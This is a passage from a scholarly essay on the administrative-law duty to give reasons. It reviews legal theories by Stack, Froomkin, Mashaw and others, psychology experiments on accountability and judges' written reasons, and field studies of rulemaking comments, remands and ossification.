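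Bressman argues that an accountable decision can still be arbitrary. A popular President might tell an agency to refuse a licence to a broadcaster he dislikes. Voters would know whom to blame, and most of them might approve, but the broadcaster would still have lost its licence for no public reason. In her view, the Constitution's checks and balances exist partly to prevent such treatment. If she is right, duties like explaining a departure from past practice serve a constitutional purpose even in a case that raises no constitutional claim, though lawyers tend to regard them as ordinary administrative law, which improves an agency's work without affecting its legitimacy.

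This makes her theory easier to reconcile with *Whitman* than Davis's was, because an agency standard may protect people from erratic treatment under a valid statute even though it cannot cure an invalid one. Having a standard does not, however, give those people a say in what it is.

### Reasons that connect an agency to Congress

Kevin Stack and David Froomkin both argue that stated reasons can restore the link between an agency's discretion and the legislature. Stack's argument in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* is partly historical. In early delegation cases, he writes, the Supreme Court asked whether a statute gave the agency a sufficient standard and whether it required the agency to state its grounds before using the power. Hughes's complaint about the missing findings in *Panama Refining* reflects the second concern. Today's constitutional test includes only the question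 about standards. Stack argues that the *Chenery* rule now addresses the second concern, because a court that judges an agency only on the grounds it gave at the time forces the agency to give some.

Stack treats *Chenery* as a default rule for reading statutes, under which a grant of power includes a duty to justify its use. On this view, Congress may legislate without explaining itself but may not pass that freedom on to others. The rule also ensures that an official who answers to Congress and the President, and not just a lawyer defending the case, has adopted the stated reason.

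Stack, in *An Administrative Jurisprudence*, later based the duty to give reasons more broadly on the rule of law. He argues that when statutes are vague, agencies write much of the law people must obey, so they must supply the justification that law requires. He adds that legal authority belongs to the particular official who holds the office, who must judge for herself what the statute demands. Departments that halted wind-energy approvals and whose only stated reason was the President's order would fail this test even if the halt was good policy.

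Froomkin (2023), in *The Death of Administrative Law*, is more concerned with what the reasons refer to. Congress can leave a result open while deciding which considerations matter. In *Overton Park*, Congress had not chosen a route through Memphis but had told the Secretary to give parks special weight. Requiring him to explain his choice in those terms ties his discretion to a legislative plan. Congress gets the benefit of his department's knowledge and keeps some control over how he uses it.

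Froomkin believes the Supreme Court under Chief Justice Roberts is giving this up. He says the Court increasingly sets its own limits in advance on what agencies may do, while demanding less explanation afterwards. He expects this to transfer power from Congress to the President, even though the Court says it is limiting delegation. *Prometheus* and *Seven County* fit his account of weaker demands for reasons. The census and immigration cases fit it less well, as does *Ohio v. EPA*, in which the majority suspended a rule because the agency had left one comment unanswered.

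His theory is the closest of these to what judges do when they compare an agency's reasons with its statute, but it also depends the most on what the statute says. If the statute's purposes conflict, as those of the wartime price law did, the agency's reasons can be connected to it only very loosely, and if it names no considerations, they can't be connected to it at all. In that case Mashaw, Schauer and Bressman can still argue that officials owe people an explanation and consistent treatment, but this would defend how the agency treats people, not its claim to be carrying out a decision of Congress.

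### Whether a reason can replace consent

Candeub (2020), in *Preference and Administrative Law*, objects that laws express preferences, and that an official who explains a preference has not shown that the public shares it. When the EPA set its ozone limit, for example, it could describe the health effects at 0.08 parts per million, but somebody had to decide how much trouble breathing was acceptable. Candeub thinks the Constitution reserves big decisions of this kind for Congress and leaves small ones to agencies. He would draw the line by economic impact, forbidding agencies to adopt rules above a certain threshold.

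Mashaw replies that, in any case, electoral consent is too weak to explain what agencies do. Voters chose the members of Congress who passed the Clean Air Act and the President who appointed the head of the EPA, but no election was about whether the ozone limit should be 0.08 parts per million. He calls theories based on the will of the voters "contextually irrelevant" when unelected officials make the decisions. In his view, we must either find another basis for calling these decisions democratic, such as public reasons, or conclude that none of them are.

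This argument is persuasive if one already thinks that agencies must keep making large decisions. Candeub does not, so he can accept the second alternative for large decisions and send them back to Congress. The dispute then depends on whether Congress could handle them. His threshold also has problems. Agencies could manipulate their estimates of economic impact, as he admits, and money is a poor measure of importance for some decisions, such as whether to send a few thousand people back to a dangerous country.

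The other theories are less vulnerable to the objection. Schauer's and Bressman's theories offer protection against erratic or spiteful treatment, which people may want from officials whether or not they voted for them. Stack and Froomkin can argue that Congress consented on the public's behalf and that stated reasons hold the agency to the statute's terms, but this works only to the extent that the statute sets terms.

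A more modest theory of democracy would also leave a smaller gap for stated reasons to fill. Matthews (2019) develops an administrative law for "democratic minimalists", who think conventional theories expect too much of citizens, leaders and institutions. Mashaw himself concedes that a democracy based on dialogue may be too demanding for most modern settings. A lower standard weakens the objection, but it doesn't show that a statement of reasons meets that standard.

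### Whether clever officials can justify anything

Candeub also argues that reason-giving merely makes an agency's preferences look reasoned. The SEC's second decision in *Chenery* could be an example, since the agency took the same shares from the same managers with a better explanation. If a capable staff can write an acceptable defence of either outcome, the losing party learns very little from reading it.

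Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule reach a related conclusion in *Thin Rationality Review* (2016) without assuming that officials are dishonest. They point out that an agency with good reason to pick something often has no good reason to pick one option over another. The evidence may not favour any option, or better evidence may not be worth gathering. For example, the FDA could explain why smoked fish needs heating, but probably not why 30 minutes was better than 29.

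Gersen and Vermeule argue that courts should accept what they call second-order reasons, such as lack of time or money, when an agency settles a matter without a justification on the merits. Under this "thin review", courts would stop requiring a rational agency to justify each choice on its merits. They think the Supreme Court already reviews agencies this way, because agencies win so often there, and that *State Farm* is an outlier. Their argument also implies that a court that insists on a reason for the exact number an agency chose may push officials to invent one.

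Each defence of reason-giving describes some limit on what a clever official can do. Under *Chenery*, she must state her reasons before she knows how challengers will attack them. If Froomkin is right, she must use the considerations Congress chose, which rules out many convenient ones. Schauer would add that a reason contrived for one case may cause her trouble in the next. The cases also show that skill has limits, since NHTSA lost the airbag case despite having plenty of lawyers and engineers.

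These limits work best against an agency that has left something out or misread its own evidence, and much less well when the evidence is open to several readings, as it was on detachable seat belts. NHTSA would probably have won that part of the case under thin review. It is harder to say whether its failure to discuss airbags would have survived, because an agency can give second-order reasons for not studying an option, but NHTSA gave none.

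Thin review may suit Mashaw's theory better than it first appears. A decision-maker who says "We could not tell which limit was better and had to choose one" gives an honest reason, and shows the reader more respect than one who feigns precision. The reason might not satisfy her, but she would know what she was disagreeing with.

### Who gains from the procedure

A duty to give reasons also gives power to whoever judges them and to whoever can afford to contest them. Mashaw describes how courts went from asking whether a policy was reasonable to asking whether the agency had explained its reasoning. Judges could then demand "reasons and yet more reasons" while maintaining that policy was not their concern. He calls the resulting obstruction of regulation an unintended consequence. Stewart likewise blames a lawyer-driven process for long delays. He wrote in 2003 that major rules took at least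 five years and that agencies were avoiding the process by using less formal and less open methods.

Access to court is as uneven as access to the comment process. People who would each gain a little from cleaner air have less reason to organise than the companies an agency regulates, and Mashaw notes that they also have more trouble getting a judge to hear them.

Stewart relies on a second control, White House review of major rules, and does not conclude that agencies should explain less. In that review, economists compare costs and benefits for everyone, including people with no lobbyist. Interest groups pull a rule in many directions and the White House pulls it towards the centre, so each can correct the other. But he concedes that cost-benefit analysis often neglects who bears the costs, and that the connection between a White House economist and the voters is "at best attenuated".

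Mashaw would separate the duty to give reasons from the right to sue. If an agency had to explain itself to everyone but only some people could take it to court, judges would gain less power and the public would still get an explanation. But officials have less incentive to explain their decisions carefully when nobody can reject the explanation. Froomkin responds that weaker duties would shift power from judges and interest groups to the President rather than to voters.

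### Procedure as political control

The political scientists Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argue in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987) that giving power to organised interests is part of the purpose of procedure. Mashaw cites their work for the view that monitoring is the main explanation for safeguards such as those in the APA.

They begin with the problem that legislators cannot easily correct an agency afterwards. For example, suppose pollution limits are rated from 0 to 10 for strictness. The House wants 3, the Senate wants 5 and the President wants 8, and they agree on a vague statute that everyone expects to produce 5. The agency then adopts 7. Both chambers would like to restore 5, but the President prefers 7 and vetoes the bill. The agency's choice stands, even though it broke the deal, unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to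 override him.

Procedure lets Congress act before that happens. The agency must publish a proposal first, so it cannot present a limit of 7 as already settled. Comments show who objects and how strongly, and the companies or groups that would lose will complain to their legislators. While the rule is still a proposal, those legislators can hold hearings or threaten the agency's budget. They do not have to watch the agency themselves or know in advance what the right limit is.

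Congress can also choose procedures that favour particular groups, which is known as stacking the deck. For instance, it can decide who bears the burden of proof. A US drug company has to show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. Under the original Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the EPA generally had to show that a chemical posed an unreasonable risk before restricting it. Neither law listed which products should reach the market, but legislators could predict that regulators would stop more drugs than chemicals.

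In a sense this restores Stewart's transmission belt without clear directives, since Congress influences the result by deciding whom the agency must listen to. It plausibly explains why legislators like procedure, and it fits Mechanick's finding that agencies first gave reasons largely to answer to Congress. It is weaker as a defence of the results, because the procedure serves the coalition that passed the statute, and a group that Congress left at a disadvantage has little reason to consider it fair. The quality of the agency's reasons also hardly matters, as long as the right people hear about the proposal in time.

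### Explanation as a costly signal

Matthew Stephenson's *A Costly Signaling Theory of "Hard Look" Judicial Review* (2006) responds to the worry about clever officials. He supposes that judges cannot tell whether a technical explanation is good, but they may still learn something from the fact that the agency produced it. A thorough explanation takes staff time and money, so an agency will produce one only if it cares enough about the policy.

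Suppose an explanation good enough to satisfy a court takes 5 units of effort. An agency that thinks its policy is worth 10 units will write the explanation, while one that thinks its policy is worth only 3 will drop the policy. A judge who receives a full explanation can therefore infer that she is dealing with the first agency, even if she cannot follow the argument.

Now suppose the effort required to explain falls to 0.5. The first agency gains 9.5 and the second gains 2.5, so both explain and the judge learns nothing from their effort. If the effort required rises to 12, neither explains, and both policies are lost, including the one worth 10. The signal works only when the effort required is between 3 and 10.

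The effort of explaining a policy also reduces its net benefit. Suppose the two kinds of agency are equally common, each values its policy at its benefit to the public, and either policy does 6.5 of harm to other people. The first policy then yields a net gain of 3.5 and the second a net loss of 3.5, so approving both is no better on average than blocking both. If a court demands an explanation that takes effort worth 5, it stops the second policy, but the effort exceeds the first policy's gain of 3.5. An explanation that takes effort worth 3.1 would still deter the second agency and leave a gain of 0.4. So a judge who accepts this theory should want explanations to be only as hard as needed to discourage weak proposals.

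The model depends on a link between what an agency values and what is good for the public. An agency that wants to please an industry or a President may be willing to write a long explanation for a harmful policy. The effort required also varies between agencies. A department with many economists may find a long explanation easy to produce, while a small agency with a better policy lacks the resources to write one.

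Even when the signal works, it shows how much the agency wanted the policy. That may help a judge decide whether to defer, but it doesn't give the losing party a reason to think the agency was entitled to decide. The signal would also weaken if explanations became easy to write, for example because software drafted them. Judges would then have to rely on the content of the explanations again.

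## Experiments on people who must justify their decisions

Several of these arguments assume that people decide differently when they have to explain themselves. Psychologists have tested this since at least the 1970s by giving participants the same problem and telling only some that they will have to justify their answers. Most participants were students, but a few researchers have recruited working judges.

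### When accountability improves judgment

Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*. They defined accountability as the expectation that one may have to justify one's beliefs or actions to somebody else. They concluded that it can weaken a bias, strengthen it or have no effect on it, depending on the circumstances. People are most likely to think self-critically if they learn that they are accountable before they form an opinion and do not know what their audience thinks. It also helps if the audience cares about accuracy and about how people reached their view, seems well informed, and has a legitimate reason to ask.

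An experiment that Tetlock published in 1983 shows why it matters when people learn that they must justify a decision. Participants read the evidence in a criminal case, with the evidence for one side first. Those who did not expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to what they read first. Those who knew in advance that they would have to justify it did not make this mistake. Those who found out only after reading the evidence did, apparently because their first impression had already shaped how they understood the later evidence.

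*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) tested three predictions about how people respond to different audiences. Uncommitted people who knew the audience's views would take the easy course and move towards those views. People who did not know the audience's views would consider several sides of the issue. People who had already committed themselves would look for arguments that they had been right. The results broadly supported all three predictions. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that people who are accountable for something they cannot undo put most of their effort into defending it, and become more extreme and rigid.

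Thinking harder does not always help, either. In another 1989 experiment, Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict a student's grades from one useful fact, such as how long he studied, mixed with irrelevant details. Participants who had to justify their predictions paid more attention to the irrelevant details than the others, presumably because they were trying to use all the information they had.

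### Accountability for process and for outcomes

An organisation can judge people on how they decide (process accountability) or on how their decisions turn out (outcome accountability). Arbitrary-and-capricious review is closer to process accountability, because a court examines how the agency reached its decision.

*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that most laboratory results favour process accountability, which means judging people on how they decide rather than on the results. In a 1992 experiment by Simonson and Staw, it reduced people's tendency to keep funding a failing course of action because they had already spent money on it. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found in 1996 that it produced better-calibrated probability judgments, meaning that events people called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time. One explanation is that people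 who answer for outcomes become anxious about things they cannot control, while people who answer for their methods know what they can do to be safe.

The advantage of process accountability depends on the task. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen suggest that it may help only when people have to weigh and combine all the information. Patil and colleagues cite an experiment in which outcome accountability hurt performance on simple analytical tasks but improved it on tasks where people had to judge a pattern as a whole.

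A longer study produced a less favourable result for process accountability. Researchers randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. Forecasters who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time, but the second group was better at sharing useful knowledge. However, forecasters find out fairly soon whether they were right, while the EPA may wait decades to learn whether an ozone limit was well chosen, and may never know for certain.

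Patil and colleagues also doubt that the earlier comparisons were fair. Participants who were accountable for process usually expected an interview about their thinking, which may have made them feel respected, while many of those accountable for outcomes were only offered money for good results. The participants who expected an interview also rarely knew which methods the interviewer would approve of, so they had a reason to consider several. Employees usually know which method is approved, and may follow it even if it is bad.

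### Chinese judges who wrote their reasons first

Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, tested whether judges are less biased if they write down their reasons before they decide. His dissertation, *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (2016), describes an earlier version in detail. In September 2016 he recruited 145 judges at a training course in Zhejiang Province. They read about a woman who used her car to chase three robbers and recover her money, and who hit their motorcycle, killing one of them. The judges had to decide whether she had acted in legitimate self-defence or was guilty of manslaughter, and if guilty, what sentence she should serve.

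Half of the judges also read that she was a government official and that the stolen money was a bribe, for which she would face a separate trial. This should not have affected their decision. Some judges decided at once, some wrote their reasons first, and others had to wait one minute before deciding. The average sentences were:

| Procedure | Money was a bribe | No bribe mentioned | Difference |
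|---|---|---|---|
| Decided at once | 2.04 years | 0.74 years | 1.30 years |
| Wrote reasons first | 0.96 years | 0.62 years | 0.34 years |
| Waited one minute first | 0.98 years | 0.65 years | 0.33 years |

Writing reasons seems to have removed about three-quarters of the bias. But each of the six groups had only about 24 judges, and a reduction this large would occur by chance between 5% and 10% of the time even if writing had no effect. The conviction rates did not differ significantly either.

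The one-minute wait worked about as well as writing, which suggests that the judges benefited from stopping to think, even without writing. However, the groups were too small to rule out a difference between the two methods. Judges who wrote reasons were also less sure of their decisions, averaging 64% confidence against 72% for judges who decided at once. Liu takes the lower confidence as a sign that the judges who wrote reasons had begun to question their first reaction.

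He also tested whether writing reasons makes judges ignore details in general. In a theft case, some judges learned that the defendant had recently been in prison for theft, which Chinese law treats as a reason for a longer sentence. Learning this added roughly a year to the sentence whether or not the judges wrote reasons first. So writing reasons appeared to reduce the influence of an irrelevant fact but not of a relevant one.

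In a related set of experiments with 184 judges, Liu again found that judges kept closer to the law when they wrote their reasons before the verdict than when they wrote them afterward. In one case, a poor man had injured someone while rushing his pregnant wife to hospital on a motorcycle, and judges who wrote their reasons first were less inclined to reduce the damages out of sympathy. In a separate experiment, telling judges that law students would discuss their decisions anonymously had no detectable effect, but this was a mild form of publicity, and a named judge facing an appeal might respond differently.

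The published article adds a finding that matters more for government agencies. Judges showed stronger bias when Liu had them delegate the writing of reasons, much as many judges have their clerks draft opinions. A judge who expects someone else to find the arguments may feel less need to test them.

Katz and Zamir's *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (2025) reports four preregistered experiments on cases where the formal legal rule conflicts with what seems fair. People who had to give written reasons followed the formal rule more closely, according to *Judicial Decision Making*, Bar-Ilan University's summary of Katz's research. This fits Liu's motorcycle case, but following the rule more closely is an improvement only if the rule is better than the exception. The finding also gives little guidance about broad mandates, where there may be no clear rule to follow.

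### Reasons that leave out what mattered

Judges can also write persuasive reasons for a biased decision. In *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, Liu and Li (2019) ran experiments in which improper factors influenced Chinese judges, then examined how the judges justified their decisions. The judges interpreted legal standards to suit the outcome, found ways to apply or avoid a law, accepted or denied that an act had caused the harm, and drew different conclusions from the same facts. Honest judges use the same techniques, so a reader of a single opinion would struggle to spot the bias. Liu and Li could detect it because they varied the improper factor and compared the groups.

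*Judicial Decision-Making* (Engel 2022), a survey of experiments on judges, contrasts this result with Liu's. Judges can rationalise a biased decision afterwards, but writing reasons beforehand reduces the bias. This gives some support to the law's distrust of post hoc reasons, although an official can decide privately and then write the reasons before announcing the decision.

In Spamann and Kloehn (2016), *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, 32 US federal judges spent 55 minutes on an appeal from an international tribunal. The researchers varied an earlier ruling and some legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. They found that the earlier ruling had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, while Engel reports that the irrelevant facts strongly affected them. Yet the judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and never mentioned those facts.

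Judges in China may not cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment. *Precedent and Chinese Judges* (Liu, Klöhn and Spamann, 2019) found the opposite mismatch there, with earlier decisions influencing the judges but rarely appearing in their stated reasons. In both countries, the judges gave the reasons that their legal system regards as proper.

The prevalence of sympathy bias is less certain. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case and found no evidence of the bias. They also found at best weak evidence that the law mattered, or that precise rules constrained the judges more than loose standards did. Each comparison had only about 30 judges per group, so the researchers could have missed a moderate effect. Katz, in *Reducing Sympathy Bias*, found the bias in studies of 300 laypeople and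 339 legal practitioners. It was weaker when he told them to interpret the law by its plain meaning instead of by what the legislature intended. That instruction probably helps less with a phrase like "public interest", which has little plain meaning.

### Whether people know their own reasons

A judge who omits the real reason for a decision may be hiding it or may not know it. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often cannot observe the causes of their own judgments and instead guess plausible ones. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied that it had affected them.

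Ben Newell and David Shanks questioned what this result proves in 2014, arguing that shoppers may have examined the stockings from left to right and preferred the last pair they looked at because it seemed slightly better. If so, "it seemed better" would accurately describe their thinking, even though position affected it.

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. Otherwise they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes citing features, such as earrings, that only the rejected woman had. The researchers called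 this choice blindness.

The same group later found similar effects with jam and tea in a supermarket and with survey answers on moral questions. But in 2013 Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the photograph experiment with an interviewer who helped some participants recall in detail how they had chosen. Those participants noticed 80% of the swaps. People may therefore be able to report more of their reasoning than they usually do, if someone questions them carefully and soon enough. An official who spends months weighing an airbag rule is also likely to remember more than someone who glanced at two faces. Both experiments show that a sincere and fluent explanation can be false, though not that most explanations are.

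### Choices that get worse

Giving reasons can also make a choice worse. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste and rate five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. The ratings of students who simply tasted the jams agreed fairly well with the experts', with an average correlation of 0.55 (1 would be perfect agreement). For students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam, the average correlation was only 0.11. Wilson and Schooler thought that these students had focused on qualities easy to put into words and changed their ratings to match.

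McMackin and Slovic found in 2000 that giving reasons hurt people's judgments of advertisements but improved their estimates of an unknown quantity. Liu argues that the jam result hardly applies to judges, whose work is mostly analytical. Much of an agency's work is analytical too, but it also has to decide how much weight to give things like the beauty of a park. Officials may give too little weight to such values if they are harder to defend on paper than a construction cost.

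### Whether the losing side accepts the reasons

Engel's survey also covers experiments by Simon and Scurich on people who read court rulings. The outcome mattered most. People who agreed with it were equally supportive whatever kind of reasoning the judge used, but those who disagreed were more accepting if the ruling acknowledged that the other side had a point. An agency that answers objections seriously might therefore gain a little acceptance from the people it overrules, though the participants were reading about other people's disputes and had lost nothing themselves.

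### Officials in groups, with time and lawyers

Court review of agencies meets several of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. An agency knows from the start that it may have to defend its rule, the court looks at its reasoning, and nobody knows which judges will hear the case. But in notice and comment, the agency asks for objections only after it has published a proposal. By then its officials may have committed themselves to the proposal and respond to comments by defending it. If the accountability research applies to them, expecting review should help most while they are still drafting the proposal.

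Officials answer to people other than judges. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, and could push them towards information acceptable to the people they felt they answered to. A civil servant whose superiors want a rule withdrawn knows their views, even if she cannot predict the court's.

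Engel describes an experiment in which panels made fewer errors than individual judges, and adding up the members' votes was enough to produce the improvement. Agency staff, however, do not usually vote as equals. Often the agency's head chooses a direction first, and the lawyers then draft the explanation. Liu's experiment on delegation is the closest of these studies to that arrangement, and its result was unfavourable. But his judges delegated a short piece of writing about an invented case, whereas an agency's lawyers may persuade the head to change a rule by telling her it will not survive in court.

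Judges who wrote reasons in Liu's self-defence case spent little more than five minutes on it in total. Officials who work on a rule for two years have more chances to notice a bad argument, but also more time to become attached to it. A chapter in the National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) calls accountability "no panacea" for intelligence agencies and recommends controlled trials inside the agencies before anyone relies on a new system.

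## Field studies of agencies that must explain themselves

Liu could make some judges write their reasons before deciding and let others decide at once. Nobody can run that experiment on federal agencies, so researchers compare proposed rules with final ones, follow cases after a court sends them back to the agency, and count failures. They can study officials making real decisions this way, but it is much harder to tell what effect the duty to explain had.

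### Whether comments change rules

Earlier research had mostly treated interest groups as influencing agencies indirectly, for example through Congress. Yackee (2006), in *Sweet-talking the fourth branch*, looked for direct influence through comments on proposed rules. She studied 40 rules issued by agencies in the Departments of Labor and Transportation, mostly in the 1990s. Coders read the comments to see whether each group wanted more regulation or less, then compared the final rule with the proposal. The final rule tended to move in the direction the comments leaned.

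Other researchers have found similar effects elsewhere. *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)* lists evidence that comments had influence at the Federal Reserve, the EPA and the Departments of Transportation and Labor, and contrasts it with an older suspicion that agencies only pretended to be responsive.

A change in the direction commenters wanted could still have another cause. Officials may have learned something new from the comments, or they may have already wanted the change and used the comments to justify it. They may also propose a stricter rule than they expect to keep, to leave room for concessions. Yackee's coding shows the direction of a change but not its size, so it doesn't distinguish relaxing a reporting deadline from abandoning a rule's main requirement.

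### Whose comments count

In a related article, also from 2006, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined about 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Businesses and their associations wrote more than half of the comments. Agencies tended to change rules in the direction business wanted but showed no such tendency towards other groups. Business comments were also more detailed on average, so the agencies may have been responding to better information rather than to who supplied it.

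The imbalance can be much larger in technical fields. *Rulemaking in the Shade* covers 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution. Industry submitted about 81% of the comments and public interest groups about 4%, with the latter taking no part in more than half of the rules. Before the EPA published its proposals, its recorded contacts with industry outnumbered those with public interest groups by roughly 170 to 1. A study that starts from the proposal misses whatever industry had already won.

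Money seems to matter among businesses too. The Regulatory Review's *When Money Talks, Agencies Listen* describes how Daniel Carpenter and colleagues studied more than 260,000 comments on the financial rules that followed the 2008 crisis. They found that wealthier organisations were more likely to comment and more successful when they did. Groups with less money may do better by forming coalitions. According to the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, the political scientist Maraam Dwidar found that agencies responded especially to coalitions whose members represented different kinds of people.

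Ordinary citizens send huge numbers of comments, but *Public Pressure*, a chapter on mass commenting, finds that most of these belong to organised campaigns and resemble signatures on a petition. Steven Balla and colleagues studied such campaigns at the EPA between 2012 and 2016 and found that the agency was less likely to change a rule in response to them than in response to technical comments. This is disappointing for anyone who hoped that comments would supply the public's consent, but court review makes it unsurprising. An agency that ignores an engineer's figures may lose in court, whereas a million people's dislike of a rule does not show that it is unreasoned.

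Balla had earlier tested the theory that Congress designs agency procedures to give the groups it favours an advantage. Congress had reformed Medicare's payments to doctors partly to move money from specialists to family doctors. When the agency running the reform took comments on its 1991 proposal, it was, if anything, more responsive to the doctors who stood to lose. Congress had opened the process to everyone, and those doctors had the most reason to take part.

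Groups can also lobby after the comment period, while the White House budget office reviews a draft rule. In a 2015 paper, Haeder and Yackee analyzed more than 1,500 rules that had gone through this review. Rules changed more when more groups lobbied. They were also more likely to change when only businesses lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. Stewart had hoped that White House review would counteract the influence of interest groups, but this result suggests that the review sometimes adds to their influence.

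### What challengers get after a remand

A challenger who wins in court often gets only a remand, and the agency may reach the same decision again, as the SEC did in *Chenery*. Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott's *To the Chevron Station* (1990) studied federal appeals court decisions from selected years between 1965 and 1988. It followed a set of remanded cases back to the agencies and found that challengers eventually obtained major changes in about 40% of them.

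That is high enough to show that a remand is usually more than a formality, though it does not show that better reasoning produced the changes. An agency might give way because it is tired of the case or because its leaders have changed, as they had by the time the Department of Transportation brought back passive restraints. The other 60% of remands were not necessarily wasted, because some of those agencies had probably made a sound decision and explained it badly. In those cases, the right response was to keep the decision and improve the explanation.

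In a 2000 study, William Jordan examined rules that the D.C. Circuit had sent back between 1985 and 1995 because it found the agency's reasoning inadequate. He concluded that agencies usually still achieved what they had set out to do. This doesn't necessarily contradict Schuck and Elliott, who asked whether the challenger gained something important. An agency can reach its goal even when the challenger does gain something, for example by keeping a pollution limit but exempting the factory that sued. Schuck and Elliott's cases also included many individual orders as well as rules.

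The least encouraging evidence comes from veterans' claims for disability and other benefits. The Board of Veterans' Appeals decides these claims, and a specialised court reviews its decisions. According to Ridgway (2018), the court avoids ruling on the merits in 80% of the cases it sends back. He reports that decades of data show this practice has greatly increased processing times and repeat remands within the agency, without changing the share of claims the Board grants.

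Ridgway calls this an extreme example, and some veterans could have won only because of a remand even though the average held steady. Still, if inadequate explanations had often concealed wrongly refused claims, the grant rate would probably have risen. He also argues that the separation of powers gives courts no good reason to send factual findings back to the agency instead of reviewing them. That seems right as a reading of *Chenery*, which protects an agency's policy choices, because the date a soldier's injury began is not a policy choice.

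Agencies can also ask for a remand before a court has ruled. Revesz (2018) writes in *Voluntary Remands* that courts grant these requests routinely and uncritically, even though they allow opportunism and political manipulation. The request effectively ends the court's role in the case. An agency that expects to lose can therefore avoid a ruling against it, and a new administration can withdraw a policy it does not want to defend. Studies that count only court judgments will miss both kinds of case.

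### Whether review slows agencies down

In 1992 Thomas McGarity argued that rulemaking had become "ossified". Agencies facing hard look review, White House review and a growing list of required analyses had to prepare for every objection a well-funded opponent might raise. He thought this made rules slow and expensive to write, made agencies reluctant to revise outdated ones, and encouraged them to act through guidance, policy statements and individual cases instead.

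The best-known example is NHTSA, the agency that lost *State Farm*. *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), by Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst, describes how NHTSA issued fewer safety standards and relied more on recalls after early defeats in court. Recalls were easier to defend because NHTSA only had to show that a particular car had a defect. But a recall fixes cars already on the road, while a standard can change how manufacturers design all their new cars. Congress may also have contributed to the shift, since it had punished NHTSA over the seat-belt interlock.

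The Yackees tested the claim on a larger scale. In 2010 they reported that federal agencies continued to issue many rules from 1983 to 2006, mostly in reasonable time, and that procedural requirements did not seem to interfere much with the number of rules or their timing. In 2012 they published a comparison of the Interior Department's rules over a longer period, from 1950 to 1990. Hard look review arrived partway through this period, so if McGarity was right, the department should have slowed down. The Yackees judged the evidence of serious or widespread ossification to be mixed and fairly weak.

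Pierce, who wants to keep hard look review, replied that ossification is real and that most of the Interior Department's rules were minor, while the ossification thesis concerns important and controversial ones. A department can issue hundreds of routine rules quickly and still take years over one that an industry is determined to stop. In 2009, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, studied 16 significant rules and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly fourteen.

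Neither side can easily observe the rules that agencies never started because they expected too much trouble. The time from proposal to final rule also leaves out the period when officials do much of the work of preparing a defence. Rules can also be slow for reasons other than procedural burden. The political scientist Rachel Potter has found that agencies deliberately hurry or delay rules depending on how friendly Congress, the courts and the White House are at the time.

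I think this evidence supports a narrower version of McGarity's claim. The duties do not seem to have stopped agencies from making rules in general, but they may well delay contested rules, which are also the ones for which people most want good reasons.

### Rules issued without a proposal

McGarity also predicted that agencies would turn to less demanding methods, and this can be partly measured. In *Federal Rulemaking* (2012), the GAO took a random sample of final rules from 2003 to 2010. Agencies had issued about 35% of major rules (mostly those with an economic effect of at least $100 million a year) and about 44% of the others without first publishing a proposal.

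These figures measure how often the public had no chance to object beforehand, not how often agencies were evading the duty. Some statutes require an agency to act at once, and agencies relied most often on the good-cause exception, whose uses include real emergencies as well as ones claimed for convenience.

Agencies asked for comments after the rule was final for 77 of the 123 major rules without a proposal in the GAO's sample. For 26 of those 77, they never responded to the comments or issued a follow-up rule. The rules were already in force, so the agencies had little reason to hurry.

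Guidance is harder to count, because agencies publish it in many forms and places. In *Strategic or Sincere?* (2010), Connor Raso looked for signs that agencies were using guidance to avoid rulemaking and concluded that they did not often do so. NHTSA's move from rulemaking to recalls may therefore be less typical than its fame suggests.

Some critics think procedure has a different main drawback. Smith argued in *Judicialization*, a 1985 essay he wrote as chairman of the Administrative Conference, that procedure cannot settle what he called decisions of will, such as whether to paint the city hall fence blue or white. He said that when officials present such a choice as the product of hearings and analysis, voters blame a bad result on poor technique instead of on the policy. Smith offered no data, and it is hard to think of anything researchers could count to test his argument.

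### Reasons that courts did not believe

A study of delay takes an agency's explanation at face value, and judges normally do too. Kranz (2025), in *When Government Gets It Right*, describes the "presumption of regularity", under which courts ordinarily trust an agency's account of how it reached a decision, what material it relied on, and why it made that decision. A challenger needs clear evidence to overcome the presumption.

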